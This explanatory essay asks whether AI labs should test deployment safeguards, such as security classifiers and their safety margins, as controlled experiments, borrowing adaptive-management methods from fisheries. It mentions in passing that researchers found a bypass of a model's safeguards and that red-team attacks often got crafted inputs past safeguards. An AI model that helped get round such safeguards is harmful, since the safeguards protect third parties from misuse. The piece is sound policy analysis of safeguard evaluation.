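# Should AI Deployment Safeguards Be Designed as Deliberate Experiments?

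## What would it mean to run a safeguard as an experiment?

A deployment safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from an AI model once people outside the company can use it. Familiar examples are refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, have to decide how strict each safeguard should be, usually without knowing what effect a different setting would have. Fisheries and wildlife managers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, and some proposed changing policies deliberately, partly to learn from the results. Whether AI labs should do the same depends on what they could learn from such a change and who would bear the risk while it ran.

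### One filter, two settings

One example is the strictness of a filter on computer-security questions. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Security requests are hard to classify because an attacker looking for a way into a program and an engineer trying to close it may ask the same question. Anthropic therefore sorted requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing exploits, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work such as debugging.

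Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It called this band of requests the "safety margin" and made it much wider than in any earlier launch. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also produces more false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks legitimate requests.

Suppose the lab wants to know how wide the margin should be. It keeps the wide setting for three months and finds no attack that it can trace to the model. The lab can't tell from this record whether the margin stopped the attackers, no capable attacker tried, some succeeded without being noticed, or a narrow margin would have stopped them just as well.

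The lab needs to know how much more harm a narrow margin would have allowed over those three months than the wide one did, so that it can weigh the difference against the value of answering more honest requests. At best, it can observe the harm under the wide margin. It can't learn the harm under a narrow margin by watching for longer, because the narrow margin was never in force.

The lab can rescore logged requests at a looser threshold and count how many would have passed. But it can't tell from the logs what those users would have done with the answers, or whether attackers would have changed their approach once they noticed the looser threshold.

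The history of Fable 5 shows the weakness of the obvious remedy, which is to compare the months before and after a change. Three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, trained a stricter classifier and restored access on July 1. It reported that the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding.

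Suppose misuse had fallen in July. The stricter classifier might have caused the fall, but it would be hard to tell, because the "before" period lasted three days, the bypass had just become public, and Anthropic was launching a programme for researchers to report new bypasses. The 99% figure would not resolve this, since it describes one known technique and not the behaviour of people looking for the next one.

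### The main safeguards

A filter is one layer among several. On models that a lab hosts itself, the main safeguards work as follows.

- Trained refusals: developers train the model, with examples or human ratings, to turn down harmful requests itself.
- Classifiers: a separate model reads the request, the answer or both, and flags or blocks what it judges harmful.
- Monitoring: the lab analyses records of use, often afterwards, for patterns of misuse that a single request may not show.
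- Account bans and suspensions: the lab cuts off a user or an organisation whose activity looks malicious.
- Access tiers: the lab gives vetted users abilities that it blocks for everyone else.
- Permission limits on agents: where a model acts through software tools, the lab or its customer restricts what it can reach, or requires a person's approval for risky steps.

Labs combine these layers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, with classifiers that watch for suspicious activity. The thresholds are partly guesswork. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which sets out the rules for business customers and developers, says that the company is still calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

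Stacking safeguards makes it harder to tell what any one of them does. A classifier may prevent a great deal in front of a compliant model, but it has little left to catch if the model already refuses nearly every dangerous request. A trial that loosened the classifier would therefore measure its contribution given the model and other safeguards in place at the time. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recognises part of this problem. It describes how developers test safeguards individually to locate a weak component, and together to find failures that appear only in combination.

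### What is missing from the evidence

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025), published with advice from a panel representing 30 countries, described "important evidence gaps" about how well safeguards work in real use. It attributed the gaps partly to labs developing and releasing models so quickly that researchers struggle to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. It also noted that attackers' methods keep changing and that shared metrics are scarce. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations, cited in the report, found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

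The full edition that followed in February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. It still lists limited evidence across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers, and it calls for greater access to data on how people use deployed models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also acknowledges that setting thresholds and developing mitigations for advanced cyber risks can be challenging.

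Attack tests, by contrast, are common. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers with ten tries could still get a crafted input past a model's safeguards about half the time, and that one crowd-sourced effort had collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they don't measure how many real users try to get past the safeguards, how many give up at the first refusal, or what the successful ones go on to do.

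### Adaptive management

Fisheries managers faced a version of the filter problem. A manager who allows the same catch every year learns how the stock fares under that catch, but very little about how it would fare under half or double. In the 1970s the ecologists C. S. Holling, Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn argued that managers could use their decisions to gather the missing evidence. In *Adaptive Management*, Williams and Brown (2013) trace that phrase's connection with natural resources to the three ecologists' work late in that decade.

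Adaptive management means managing an uncertain system so that each policy also produces knowledge for improving the next one. In Williams and Brown's version, managers first agree on objectives, list the alternative actions and write down what competing models predict for each. They then act, monitor the outcome, compare it with the predictions and use what they learn to make the next decision, since the purpose of learning is to improve management.

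Monitoring a safeguard is not enough to make it an experiment. Williams and Brown say one obstacle to adaptive management is the mistaken belief that collecting data makes a project adaptive. They also acknowledge that the approach, though appealing, has produced relatively few success stories.

*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) distinguishes three ways of adapting, and each has a counterpart in the security filter.

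Under trial and error, early choices are essentially haphazard, and managers later keep whatever seemed to work better. A lab working this way picks a margin by feel, narrows it when programmers complain, widens it after an embarrassing bypass, and stops adjusting it when the problems subside. The lab may end up with a good setting, but it can't tell whether the problems subsided because of the setting or because few happened to arise that quarter.

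In passive adaptive management, managers use past data to build a single best model of the system, choose the policy that would be right if the model were correct, and revise the model as data arrive. A lab might conclude from its attack tests that attackers commonly use low-risk security answers to work toward real attacks, and set a wide margin. Anthropic's stated approach is closest to this mode because it chose a cautious setting and said that the classifiers might change with feedback and lessons from real use. Passive management is sensible where mistakes could be catastrophic, but the policy can prevent managers from collecting the data that would correct their model.

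As an invented example, suppose one hypothesis is that every 10,000 low-risk answers contribute to one attack, and a rival hypothesis is that they contribute to none because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If the wide margin blocks nearly all such requests, both hypotheses predict almost no attacks by this route, so a year of data will hardly distinguish them. If a narrow margin lets through 100,000 answers a month, the first hypothesis predicts about ten attacks a month and the second predicts none.

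In active adaptive management, managers consider several rival models and choose a policy partly to learn which of them is right. A deliberate change of this sort is called a probe. For the filter, a probe might be a narrower margin for some customers over a limited period, with a plan for tracking the results. Managers need not probe at every opportunity, since the knowledge may not be worth what it takes to get it. Decision tables can make this tradeoff explicit.

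Evidence that is easier to gather can also make one hypothesis more likely before anyone changes the filter. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. This supports the "help elsewhere" hypothesis for those requests, though it only shows what the models can do, not what attackers would do with them.

### The parts of an experiment

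Suppose a lab ran that probe on 2,000 business customers. The baseline is the wide margin already in force. The arms are the policies the lab is comparing, here the wide margin and a narrower one. The units are what the lab assigns to the arms, here the business customers.

The choice of unit affects how well the two arms stay separate. If the lab assigned employees individually, a programmer whose request the filter blocked could ask a colleague in the other arm to submit it, which would blur the difference between the arms. An effect of one arm on units outside it is called a spillover. Existing safeguards already act on different units. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend a single end user if the customer has supplied an identifier for each one, and otherwise the entire organisation.

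Random assignment means that a lottery decides which organisation goes into which arm. The access tiers show why this is needed. OpenAI lowers classifier refusals for defenders it has vetted, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a similar programme for qualifying security professionals. If vetted customers caused no more harm than others despite their looser filters, the reason could equally be that looser filters are safe or that vetting picked out careful people. Under a lottery, the filter customers get doesn't depend on who they are, so with enough organisations a lasting difference between the arms is evidence of the filter's effect.

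Running the arms side by side also deals with the before-and-after problem, because both arms are exposed to the same news, model updates and wave of attackers. Williams and Brown distinguish this parallel approach, in which managers apply several interventions at once to different units, from a sequential one, in which they try interventions one at a time.

The last element is a stopping rule, which is a condition set in advance for ending an arm early. For example, the lab might close the narrow-margin arm after the first confirmed attack that drew on an answer from that arm. The condition is set in advance because people who have invested in a trial can find reasons to continue it. Even a strict rule limits harm only if the lab detects it in time.

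### Adding protection, removing it and changing it for everyone

People use the word "experiment" for changes that carry quite different risks. A lab can add protection for some customers and leave the rest at the baseline. OpenAI does something similar when it blocks individual suspicious requests from organisations with zero data retention, in addition to the account-level measures that apply to others. The main drawback of an added layer is more false refusals for the customers who receive it.

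A lab can instead remove protection from some units, as both companies do for vetted security professionals. Those customers benefit, but any extra harm may fall on people who never dealt with the lab and cannot leave the trial, such as the owners of a system that somebody attacks.

A lab can also change a safeguard for everyone and see what happens, as Anthropic did when it reopened Fable 5 in July with the stricter classifier. The lab can then compare results before and after the change, but it has no group still on the old setting for comparison. In all of these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic chose who got which setting by vetting, by contract or by including everybody, so none of the changes was a randomised experiment.

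Whether a trial adds or removes protection depends on the baseline, which labs set at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company intentionally released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false refusals, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. That left hardly any protection to add, so a trial of a different setting would almost have to loosen the filter for some users. If the company had launched with a loose filter, it could have tested a strict one by adding protection, but only after exposing the public to the loose one. Both trials would compare the same two filters and could produce the same estimate of the difference between them.

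## When is a probe worth its risk?

A probe carries a risk while it runs, because some units receive a policy that may be worse than the one they had. The benefit comes later, and only if the result changes a decision. Walters and Holling weigh the risk against the benefit in decision tables, where each row is a policy, each column is a hypothesis about how the system works, and each cell gives the value of following that policy if that hypothesis is true.

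### A table with two policies

Their second table describes a group of similar units, such as lakes or separate fish populations, that managers can treat independently. All are under one baseline policy, worth 1.0 per unit per year, and a proposed experimental policy might be better.

| Policy | If the baseline is already best | If the probe is better |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probe | 0.5 | 1.2 |

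A failed probe halves a unit's yield for the year, a larger loss than the one-fifth gain from a successful one. Walters and Holling also assume that the effects are unlikely to outlast the year, so the unit recovers if the manager stops the probe. Much of the case against probing concerns systems that don't recover this way.

Let p be the probability that the baseline is already best, in which case the probe fails. The expected value of the probe is 0.5p + 1.2(1 − p), or 1.2 − 0.7p, which exceeds 1.0 only if p is below 2/7, or about 29%. A manager who must treat all units alike and expects to learn nothing from the result should therefore switch only when more than about 71% confident that the new policy is better.

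That threshold depends on the payoffs. In Walters and Holling's other table, which concerns a stock that may be far below its most productive size, a successful experiment doubles the long-term value and the threshold rises to 2/3. They add that the increase in value would be smaller if managers cared little about future harvests, because the sacrifice comes years before the gain.

At even odds the probe in the table above is worth 0.85, so testing one unit for a year yields 0.15 less than the baseline on average. In return, the test offers the value of information, which is the expected gain from making later decisions with better knowledge. A manager who knew which hypothesis was true would keep the baseline half the time, for 1.0, and switch the other half, for 1.2. The average is 1.1, compared with 1.0 for a manager who doesn't know and sticks to the baseline. Knowing the answer is therefore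 worth 0.1 per unit per year, or 1.0 a year across ten units. If a single test settled the question, a manager with ten units would recover the 0.15 about two months after the test, while a manager with one unit would need a year and a half.

*What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?*, by Parma, Amarasekare and colleagues, includes a table of this kind for Serengeti wildebeest, adapted from work by Pascual and Hilborn. Biologists didn't know how strongly dry-season rainfall affects the herd's reproduction. Hunters get the largest long-term harvest by taking 3% of the herd each year if the effect is weak, 9% if it is intermediate, and 12% if it is strong. If the three hypotheses are equally likely, taking 9% gives the highest expected harvest, about 72,700 animals. A manager who knew which hypothesis was right could expect about 78,700, so the information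 is worth about 6,000 animals.

The same table gives the chance that the herd falls below 250,000, its historical low, within 200 years. That chance averages about 32% at a 9% harvest and 16% at a 6% harvest. The expected yields differ by only about 300 animals, so a table of yields alone would have hidden nearly all of the difference between the two harvest rates.

### How many units to test

One test rarely settles anything, because yields vary for reasons unrelated to the policy. Walters and Holling therefore treat p as a quantity that managers revise each year by Bayes' theorem. If L is the likelihood of the observed results when the baseline is best, and L′ is their likelihood when the probe is better, the new probability of failure is:

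p(next year) = L·p / [L·p + L′·(1 − p)]

In the worked case, each unit's yield varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25), nearly as large as the 0.7 gap between the two predictions for the probe. If the odds start even and a single unit yields exactly 1.2, the value the optimistic hypothesis predicts, p falls from 0.50 to about 0.27, barely under the 2/7 threshold. If five independent units average 1.2 instead, p falls below 0.01.

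Noise also reduces the value of a test. A manager who tests one unit for one year at even odds, then keeps whichever policy did better, gains about 0.03 per unit in each later year. With perfect knowledge the manager would gain 0.1, but a noisy result sometimes leads them to reject a good policy or adopt a bad one. With ten units, the manager gains 0.3 a year, twice the 0.15 lost in the test, but with only one unit it takes five years to recover that loss.

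A full solution has to consider every later year, since this year's results affect what is worth testing next year. Walters and Holling computed it by stochastic dynamic programming, which works backward from the last year to find the best choice for each possible state of knowledge. For ten units that vary independently, the best policy was to test all ten when p is below about 0.45 and progressively fewer as p rises. When p is between 2/7 and 0.45, the manager accepts an expected loss in the first year to learn more. At p = 0.45, the probe has an expected value of 0.885 per unit, so testing all ten lowers the first year's expected value by about 1.15.

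A statistician would probably have tested five units and left five alone, which gives the most precise comparison. Walters and Holling note that this balanced design would be the scientific optimum every year, whatever the value of p. But their managers care about total yield and only secondarily about precision, so the best number of test units changes with p. Walters and Holling found nothing in the optimal policies that matched standard ideas of statistical significance.

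The result changes when the units respond to the same outside events. In an unusually warm year all ten lakes may do well, and managers then learn little more from ten good results than from one. Walters and Holling found that managers should test fewer units in this case and give up testing altogether at a lower probability of failure.

### Minor probes and unique systems

Walters and Holling calculated that the best policy in any year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. A cautious manager might prefer to change the policy slightly and watch what happens, but they found that such minor experiments lower average performance without making managers learn much faster. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, calls this compromise "tinkering" and reports that every optimisation result then available counted against it.

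If the probe in the table above were half as strong, with outcomes of 0.75 and 1.1 instead of 0.5 and 1.2, its expected loss at even odds would fall from 0.15 to 0.075 per unit-year. But the gap between the two predictions would also halve, from 0.7 to 0.35, while the noise stayed the same. The number of observations a manager needs to tell two averages apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the weaker probe would need four times as many. The total expected loss for the same knowledge would therefore double. With a probe a tenth as strong, it would be ten times that of the full-strength probe.

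This calculation assumes that losses grow in proportion to the size of the change. If they grow with its square, a weak probe and a strong one cause the same total loss for equal knowledge. If they grow faster than that, the weak probe causes less. So the advice against tinkering is sound for a salmon harvest that falls by a tenth or a half, but much less so for a safeguard whose complete removal could cause a disaster.

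Walters illustrates the choice with a ring he calls "Koonce's donut". In the hole, managers change too little to learn, and their uncertainty grows. Outside the ring, changes are too large for anyone to defend the risk. The useful probes lie within the ring, but nobody knows in advance where it begins and ends.

For some systems, there may be almost no probe that is both informative and acceptably safe. Walters and Holling conclude that when a system is unique, what managers could learn by disturbing it often doesn't justify the risk. They can only compare one period with another, and a failed probe harms the whole system. Fisheries managers long tried to learn by applying one policy after another to an entire stock, which Walters and Holling call "sad experience". Modest changes left the uncertainty in place, and changes drastic enough to give a clear answer were socially or economically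 unacceptable.

Walters suggests two ways to make a probe safer. Managers can divide the system into parts that respond alike and vary the policy between them, or they can invest in better monitoring and in the ability to reverse course, so that they can detect the effects of a smaller change and limit the damage from a bad one. Decision tables can help managers find such options. In Walters and Holling's experience, people who see a table in which every choice looks bad get frustrated and look for a safer experiment.

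### Waiting before an irreversible step

The case for caution applies when effects could last longer than the one year the table assumes. Its best-known statement is the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk, so a lab that wanted to narrow a filter's safety margin would have to show that the change was safe.

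An economic argument supports the principle. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed irreversible decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

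This is because the average leaves out the chance to decide later with better knowledge. Suppose a forest is equally likely to be worth 2, if it holds valuable species, or 0, if it doesn't, and that farmland in its place would be worth 1.1. A planner who must decide today cuts the forest down, because it is worth only 1.0 on average. A planner who can wait for biologists to survey the forest keeps it if it is worth 2 and farms the land otherwise, for an average of 1.55. Waiting adds 0.45, so it is the better choice unless the planner loses more than that by starting the farm late.

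In Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the general formula for this option value is:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E means expected value. The first term is the average value of the better choice when a person chooses after learning the facts, and the second is the higher of the two choices' average values today. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

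Narrowing a safeguard's margin is partly reversible. A lab can restore a wide margin within hours, but it can't recall the answers that the narrow margin let through. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is almost fully irreversible, because people who have copied them can remove the safeguards on their own machines. The option argument is strongest against such steps.

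Its force also depends on where the knowledge comes from. The forest planner gained by waiting because a survey would arrive whether or not anybody cut a tree. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and contrast it with "dependent learning", in which only the development itself produces the information. An oil company can't find out whether a field off California holds commercial quantities of oil until it drills an exploratory well. Where learning is dependent, Fisher and Hanemann agree with critics of the original argument that the case for some development becomes stronger. Delay would preserve the option to decide later but would not produce the information needed to decide well.

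Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for the environment, since biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat. They also noted that the amount of development matters, because if one small well reveals everything, the company should drill only that well and wait.

For safeguards, the answer depends on the question. Separate research can show whether a filter blocks known attacks and whether weaker models give the same help, so a lab should do that research before it weakens a safeguard. How real attackers respond to a looser filter is closer to the oil field. Other companies' products or past changes may give partial evidence, but a direct answer requires giving some users the looser filter.

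The economists also place limits on the argument. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. Arrow and Fisher argue that irreversibility reduces the expected benefit of an act, and that the decision-maker then compares what remains with the cost, so an irreversible act can still be justified.

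### Thresholds that nobody can see

Some systems change abruptly when they cross a threshold, which is a worse property than irreversibility. A lake can absorb nutrients for years and then fill with algae, and a forest can survive many fires before another turns it to savanna. If nobody knows where the threshold is, crossing it may be the only direct way to find it.

*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) models a person who draws on a reserve that also rises and falls by chance. The reserve collapses into a worse state if it ever falls to a threshold whose level is unknown. The paper proves that the right decision depends on the reserve's present level and its lowest level so far. The person learns more about where the threshold lies only when the reserve reaches a new low, which is also the only time the reserve can collapse.

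Raising use of a resource in steps to find the threshold at which it collapses is a poor kind of experiment. Suppose that use is safe at 40 and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100. Raising use to 50 carries a one-in-six chance of collapse. If the system survives, the user learns only that the threshold is above 50, not how close it is, and the next step, to 60, carries a one-in-five chance. Each step of the same size is riskier than the one before. In Walters and Holling's table, by contrast, a test on one lake produced a result that managers could use on the other nine.

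Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds?*, studies a resource that replenishes fully but collapses if total use in any one period exceeds an unknown threshold. In his model, if raising use is worthwhile at all, the users should raise it once, by an amount they choose, rather than probe gradually in repeated steps. If the resource does not collapse, they should stay at the new level.

Both models assume that the user notices the collapse. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) drops that assumption. Past actions accumulate into a stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere. When the stock passes an unknown tipping point, nothing visible happens, but the annual chance of a catastrophe jumps from zero to a positive rate. The decision-maker can only watch for the catastrophe and draw conclusions from its absence.

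Those conclusions are weak. In the simplest version of the model, let q be the initial probability that the tipping point already lies behind, and Δ the rate at which catastrophes then arrive. After a time t without one, the probability has fallen to:

q(t) = q·e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q·e^(−Δt))

If q is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2 a year, three months without visible harm lower the probability that the damage is already done from 50% to about 49%, and a year without visible harm lowers it to 45%. A rule that ends the trial only after visible harm would have let the trial continue, even though this probability had hardly changed.

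In Guillouet and Martimort's model, survival is a reason for caution. It makes it more likely that the threshold still lies ahead and that restraint can avoid it, so the decision-maker chooses lower actions for much of the path. Actions rise again only when the threshold has almost certainly been crossed, because caution then no longer serves a purpose. Climate models that include learning also tend to support caution. In the simulations in Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014), the policymaker learns about a threshold from the system's response, and the possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax and lowered peak warming by up to half a degree.

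It is unclear how common such thresholds are. A team led by Helmut Hillebrand of the University of Oldenburg analysed published results from more than 4,600 field experiments on ecosystems and found little evidence of thresholds. But the team warned that people who look for tipping points may overlook gradual damage, which can be just as serious.

Misuse of AI models probably includes both kinds of harm. If a looser security filter lets through somewhat more help for ordinary intrusions, harm should rise roughly with the number of answers, and the lab could detect the rise and end the trial. A biology filter is harder to test this way, because many of the additional answers might do no harm until one supplies the step that a capable group was missing, and the lab might not find out for months.

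### A catastrophic loss in the table

The worst outcome Walters and Holling consider is a year at half yield. A small chance of a much larger loss can change their conclusion. If a probe has a 0.2 probability of failure, its expected value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.06, a gain of 0.06 over the baseline. Suppose the probe also has a small probability r of causing a loss of 1,000, equal to a thousand years of the baseline yield of one unit. The expected loss is then 1,000r, which cancels the gain when r is 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000.

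An ordinary trial can't measure a probability that small. A trial on ten lakes or 2,000 customers would most likely produce no disaster, whether r was zero or twice the break-even figure, so the decision depends on what people believed about r before the trial. If the loss were 10,000, the break-even probability would fall to 6 in a million, and nobody could claim to know a new policy's risk that precisely.

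Learning only slightly raises the risk a manager could accept. Across ten units, perfect knowledge at even odds was worth 1.0 a year, or 10 over ten years without any discount for delay. A 1 in 100 chance of losing 1,000 cancels that gain. A one-off probe with a disaster risk clearly below 1 in 100 might still be worthwhile if it settled the question and the benefits lasted ten years. Safeguards on AI models seldom stay relevant that long, because labs replace the models within months.

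Expected values may also be the wrong guide when one outcome is so bad. A manager could instead choose the policy whose worst case is least bad, which here means keeping the baseline. Walters and Holling consider this attitude hard to justify in public decisions, where the manager represents many people with varied interests, but they concede that decision theorists have no generally accepted way to combine odds and outcomes into one best public policy. Averaging over many lakes and years is reasonable when the possible loss is a depleted lake, but much harder to defend when the loss would leave no later years to average over.

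### The baseline is a gamble too

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that the baseline is safe, and it may not be. Parma and colleagues insist that delaying action is itself a management decision with its own harms. A forest manager who puts off a controlled burn until the science improves may get a much larger wildfire, and an agency that waits for better data before capturing rare animals for breeding may lose the species.

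The baseline also changes even when managers keep their policy constant. Walters observes that the relation between a fish stock and its yield drifts as the climate, the fish and their predators change, so old data become less relevant and uncertainty grows unless something disturbs the system. Conditions change faster for AI safeguards. Attackers find new techniques and labs put stronger models behind the same filter, so last year's estimate of the filter's effect may no longer hold.

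The comparison therefore has to include the chance of a disaster under each policy. Suppose the probe carries a risk of 14 in 100,000 of losing 1,000, and the baseline already carries a risk of 10 in 100,000 of the same loss. The probe adds only 4 in 100,000, an expected loss of 0.04 against a gain of 0.06, so it is worth running. Its total risk alone would rule it out, since 14 in 100,000 is more than twice the break-even figure. If the probe is a stricter filter that lowers the risk, the reduction counts in its favour. A strong precautionary rule that forbids any policy with some chance of disaster would also forbid the baseline.

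The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy. Spending on emissions controls may be impossible to recover, but the warming that continues while controls are delayed is irreversible too. A wide safety margin on a security filter can also do harm, because the engineers it blocks may leave flaws unfixed.

This reply doesn't make the two gambles equivalent. People usually know more about a baseline than about a probe, and decades without a disaster at least show that a policy's yearly risk is not high. A fishery may have fifty years of such records, while a frontier lab may have only a few months with a given model and filter, and may have missed some harm in that time. The lab therefore has less reason than a fisheries agency to trust its baseline, but that doesn't give it more reason to trust the alternative.

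A risky probe of a system near collapse can be trusted only if somebody can carry out its stopping rule quickly enough. Walters describes an example from the Great Lakes of North America, where lamprey, a parasitic fish, kill lake trout. The losses matter little when trout are plentiful, but lamprey remain good at finding trout when few are left, so heavy fishing can tip the stock into a sudden crash. Yields are highest near that tipping point. A "surfing" manager would let fishing increase until a collapse began, then cut back quickly enough for the stock to recover. Walters thought that monitoring could detect the collapse in time, but that a political fight over the tourist trade might delay the cut by years.

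### Many units or one shared system

Most of this reasoning depends on whether the manager has many units or one. With ten independent units, a modest loss on a few can teach the manager something about all of them. If there is only one system, any loss falls on the whole of it, and the manager has no good comparison to learn from. A frontier lab has thousands of business customers and can give each a different setting, so it appears to resemble a manager with an unusually large number of lakes.

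The resemblance is close for some outcomes. A filter that wrongly blocks a programmer at one company has little effect on programmers elsewhere, so the lab can compare false refusals across companies almost as if the companies were separate lakes. A failure wastes some of one customer's time, and the lab can reverse it.

For others it does not hold. Attackers can open accounts wherever the filter is loosest, and a bypass one of them finds may reach everyone through a public forum. The damage may also affect people without accounts. The official response can also link the units. For instance, the export controls on Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend the model for every customer, including those who had never seen the Amazon bypass.

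Walters and Holling encountered this mixture in the Columbia River Basin, where managers were trying to rebuild salmon runs. The managers could repeat habitat improvements in small streams many times, and a few upriver changes at least a handful of times. But all the runs passed the same lower dams and swam in the same ocean, so changes there affected every stream at once. Walters and Holling proposed nesting the experiments by scale, with each change tested at the level where its effects stay contained. Before treating its customers as separate units, a lab using this approach would have to ask how far each possible harm could spread.

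## Where did probing help fish and wildlife managers?

Few managers have ten independent lakes to work with. Managers on Australia's North West Shelf had a single stretch of seabed, and they learned about it by dividing it into zones that were fished differently.

### A changed catch on the North West Shelf

The North West Shelf is a shallow tropical sea off Western Australia with more than 600 species of bottom-living fish. Japanese trawlers worked part of it from 1959 to 1963. A much larger Taiwanese fleet arrived in 1972. Its vessels worked in pairs, towing a net between them, and by 1974 the fleet was trawling for about 80,000 hours a year. Australia took control of the waters in 1979 and licensed the fleet to keep fishing, subject to catch quotas and a minimum mesh size.

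In *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, Sainsbury (1991) compared research surveys made between 1962 and 1983. Over that period, emperors and tropical snappers, which sell well in Australia, fell from 40–60% of the fish community by weight to about 10%. Threadfin breams and lizardfish rose from about 10% to about 25%. The total weight of fish on the shelf stayed roughly the same.

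The change made little difference to the Taiwanese fleet, because emperors, snappers and breams fetched similar prices in Taiwan. But it left little for Australian fishers, who caught emperors and snappers in baited traps and couldn't make money from breams. They were confined to small areas that trawlers had barely touched, and landed only 300 to 500 tonnes a year. The government wanted more Australian involvement in the fishery, so its managers needed to know whether the old mix of fish could return and whether it was worth trying to bring it back.

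### Four explanations for the same decline

Sainsbury considered four explanations, each of which he turned into a simple population model.

- Processes within each species: emperors and snappers reproduce too slowly to withstand heavy trawling. Breams and lizardfish increased because the nets removed older fish, which may have been eating the young or otherwise holding back the population.
- Competition from emperors and snappers: these fish had kept the breams and lizardfish down, so removing them let the others multiply.
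- Competition from breams and lizardfish: these fish hold back the emperors and snappers, which would therefore recover better if the breams and lizardfish declined.
- Loss of habitat: the nets tore up the sponges and soft corals that emperors and snappers live among, leaving open sand that suits the other two groups.

Some direct evidence supported the habitat explanation. Research trawls brought up far fewer sponges in 1979 than in 1963. In 1983 researchers fixed a camera to a trawl net and photographed the seabed ahead of it. Emperors appeared in 2.1% of the frames that showed large sponges or similar growth, but in only 0.3% of the others. Breams and lizardfish were more common over open sand. The photographs showed where the fish preferred to live, but not whether a shortage of sponges was limiting their numbers.

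The historical records couldn't show which explanation was right either. Trawling, fish numbers and the state of the seabed had changed together, and all four explanations predict fewer emperors and more breams after years of heavy trawling. The fleet's logbooks grouped the catch into broad commercial categories and left out the fish that crews threw back. Sainsbury found that all four models could reproduce the main changes. He used two sets of parameters for each model, because the data could be interpreted in more than one way, and gave the eight versions equal probability, so the habitat explanation started at 25%.

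The models gave similar results for the past but very different predictions for a future trap fishery. Traps could take about 2,600 tonnes of emperors and snappers a year indefinitely if slow reproduction explained the decline, or about 9,000 tonnes if the cause was lost habitat and the habitat grew back.

### What the experiment was worth

Sainsbury then calculated what each policy would earn for Australia, discounting later income by about 5% a year. Australia could keep the trawlers, whose owners paid about A$0.5 million a year for access, or replace them with a trap fishery at one of three intensities. Moderate trapping would earn the most if any of the first three explanations was right. If the habitat explanation was right, trapping three times as hard would earn about twice as much as moderate trapping. But if managers chose the harder trapping and that explanation was wrong, Australia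 would earn only about half as much as it could have.

The first three explanations all led to the same decision, so the managers gained nothing by telling them apart. Only the habitat explanation could change the decision. Moderate trapping was the better choice unless the probability of that explanation was above about 33%, in which case harder trapping was better. Results only one and a half times as likely under the habitat explanation as under the others would have raised its probability from 25% to about 33%.

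Nobody knew whether Australians would build a large trap fishery on such a remote coast, even if fish were plentiful. Sainsbury put the chance at 50%. If they never built one, the managers would have done better to keep collecting fees from the trawlers.

The table gives the expected value of the main options in millions of Australian dollars. In the trials, all fishing stops in the trial area for the first year or two, then trap fishers move in, and managers choose a long-term policy at the end.

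| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep trawling indefinitely | 10.0 |
| Switch to moderate trapping at once | 35.4 |
| Keep trawling for 5 years with annual surveys, then choose | 35.6 |
| 5-year trial on the whole shelf | 37.4 |
| 2-year trial on half the shelf | 35.9 |
| 5-year trial on half the shelf | 40.6 |
| 10-year trial on half the shelf | 40.5 |
| 15-year trial on half the shelf | 39.8 |
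| 20-year trial on half the shelf | 38.6 |

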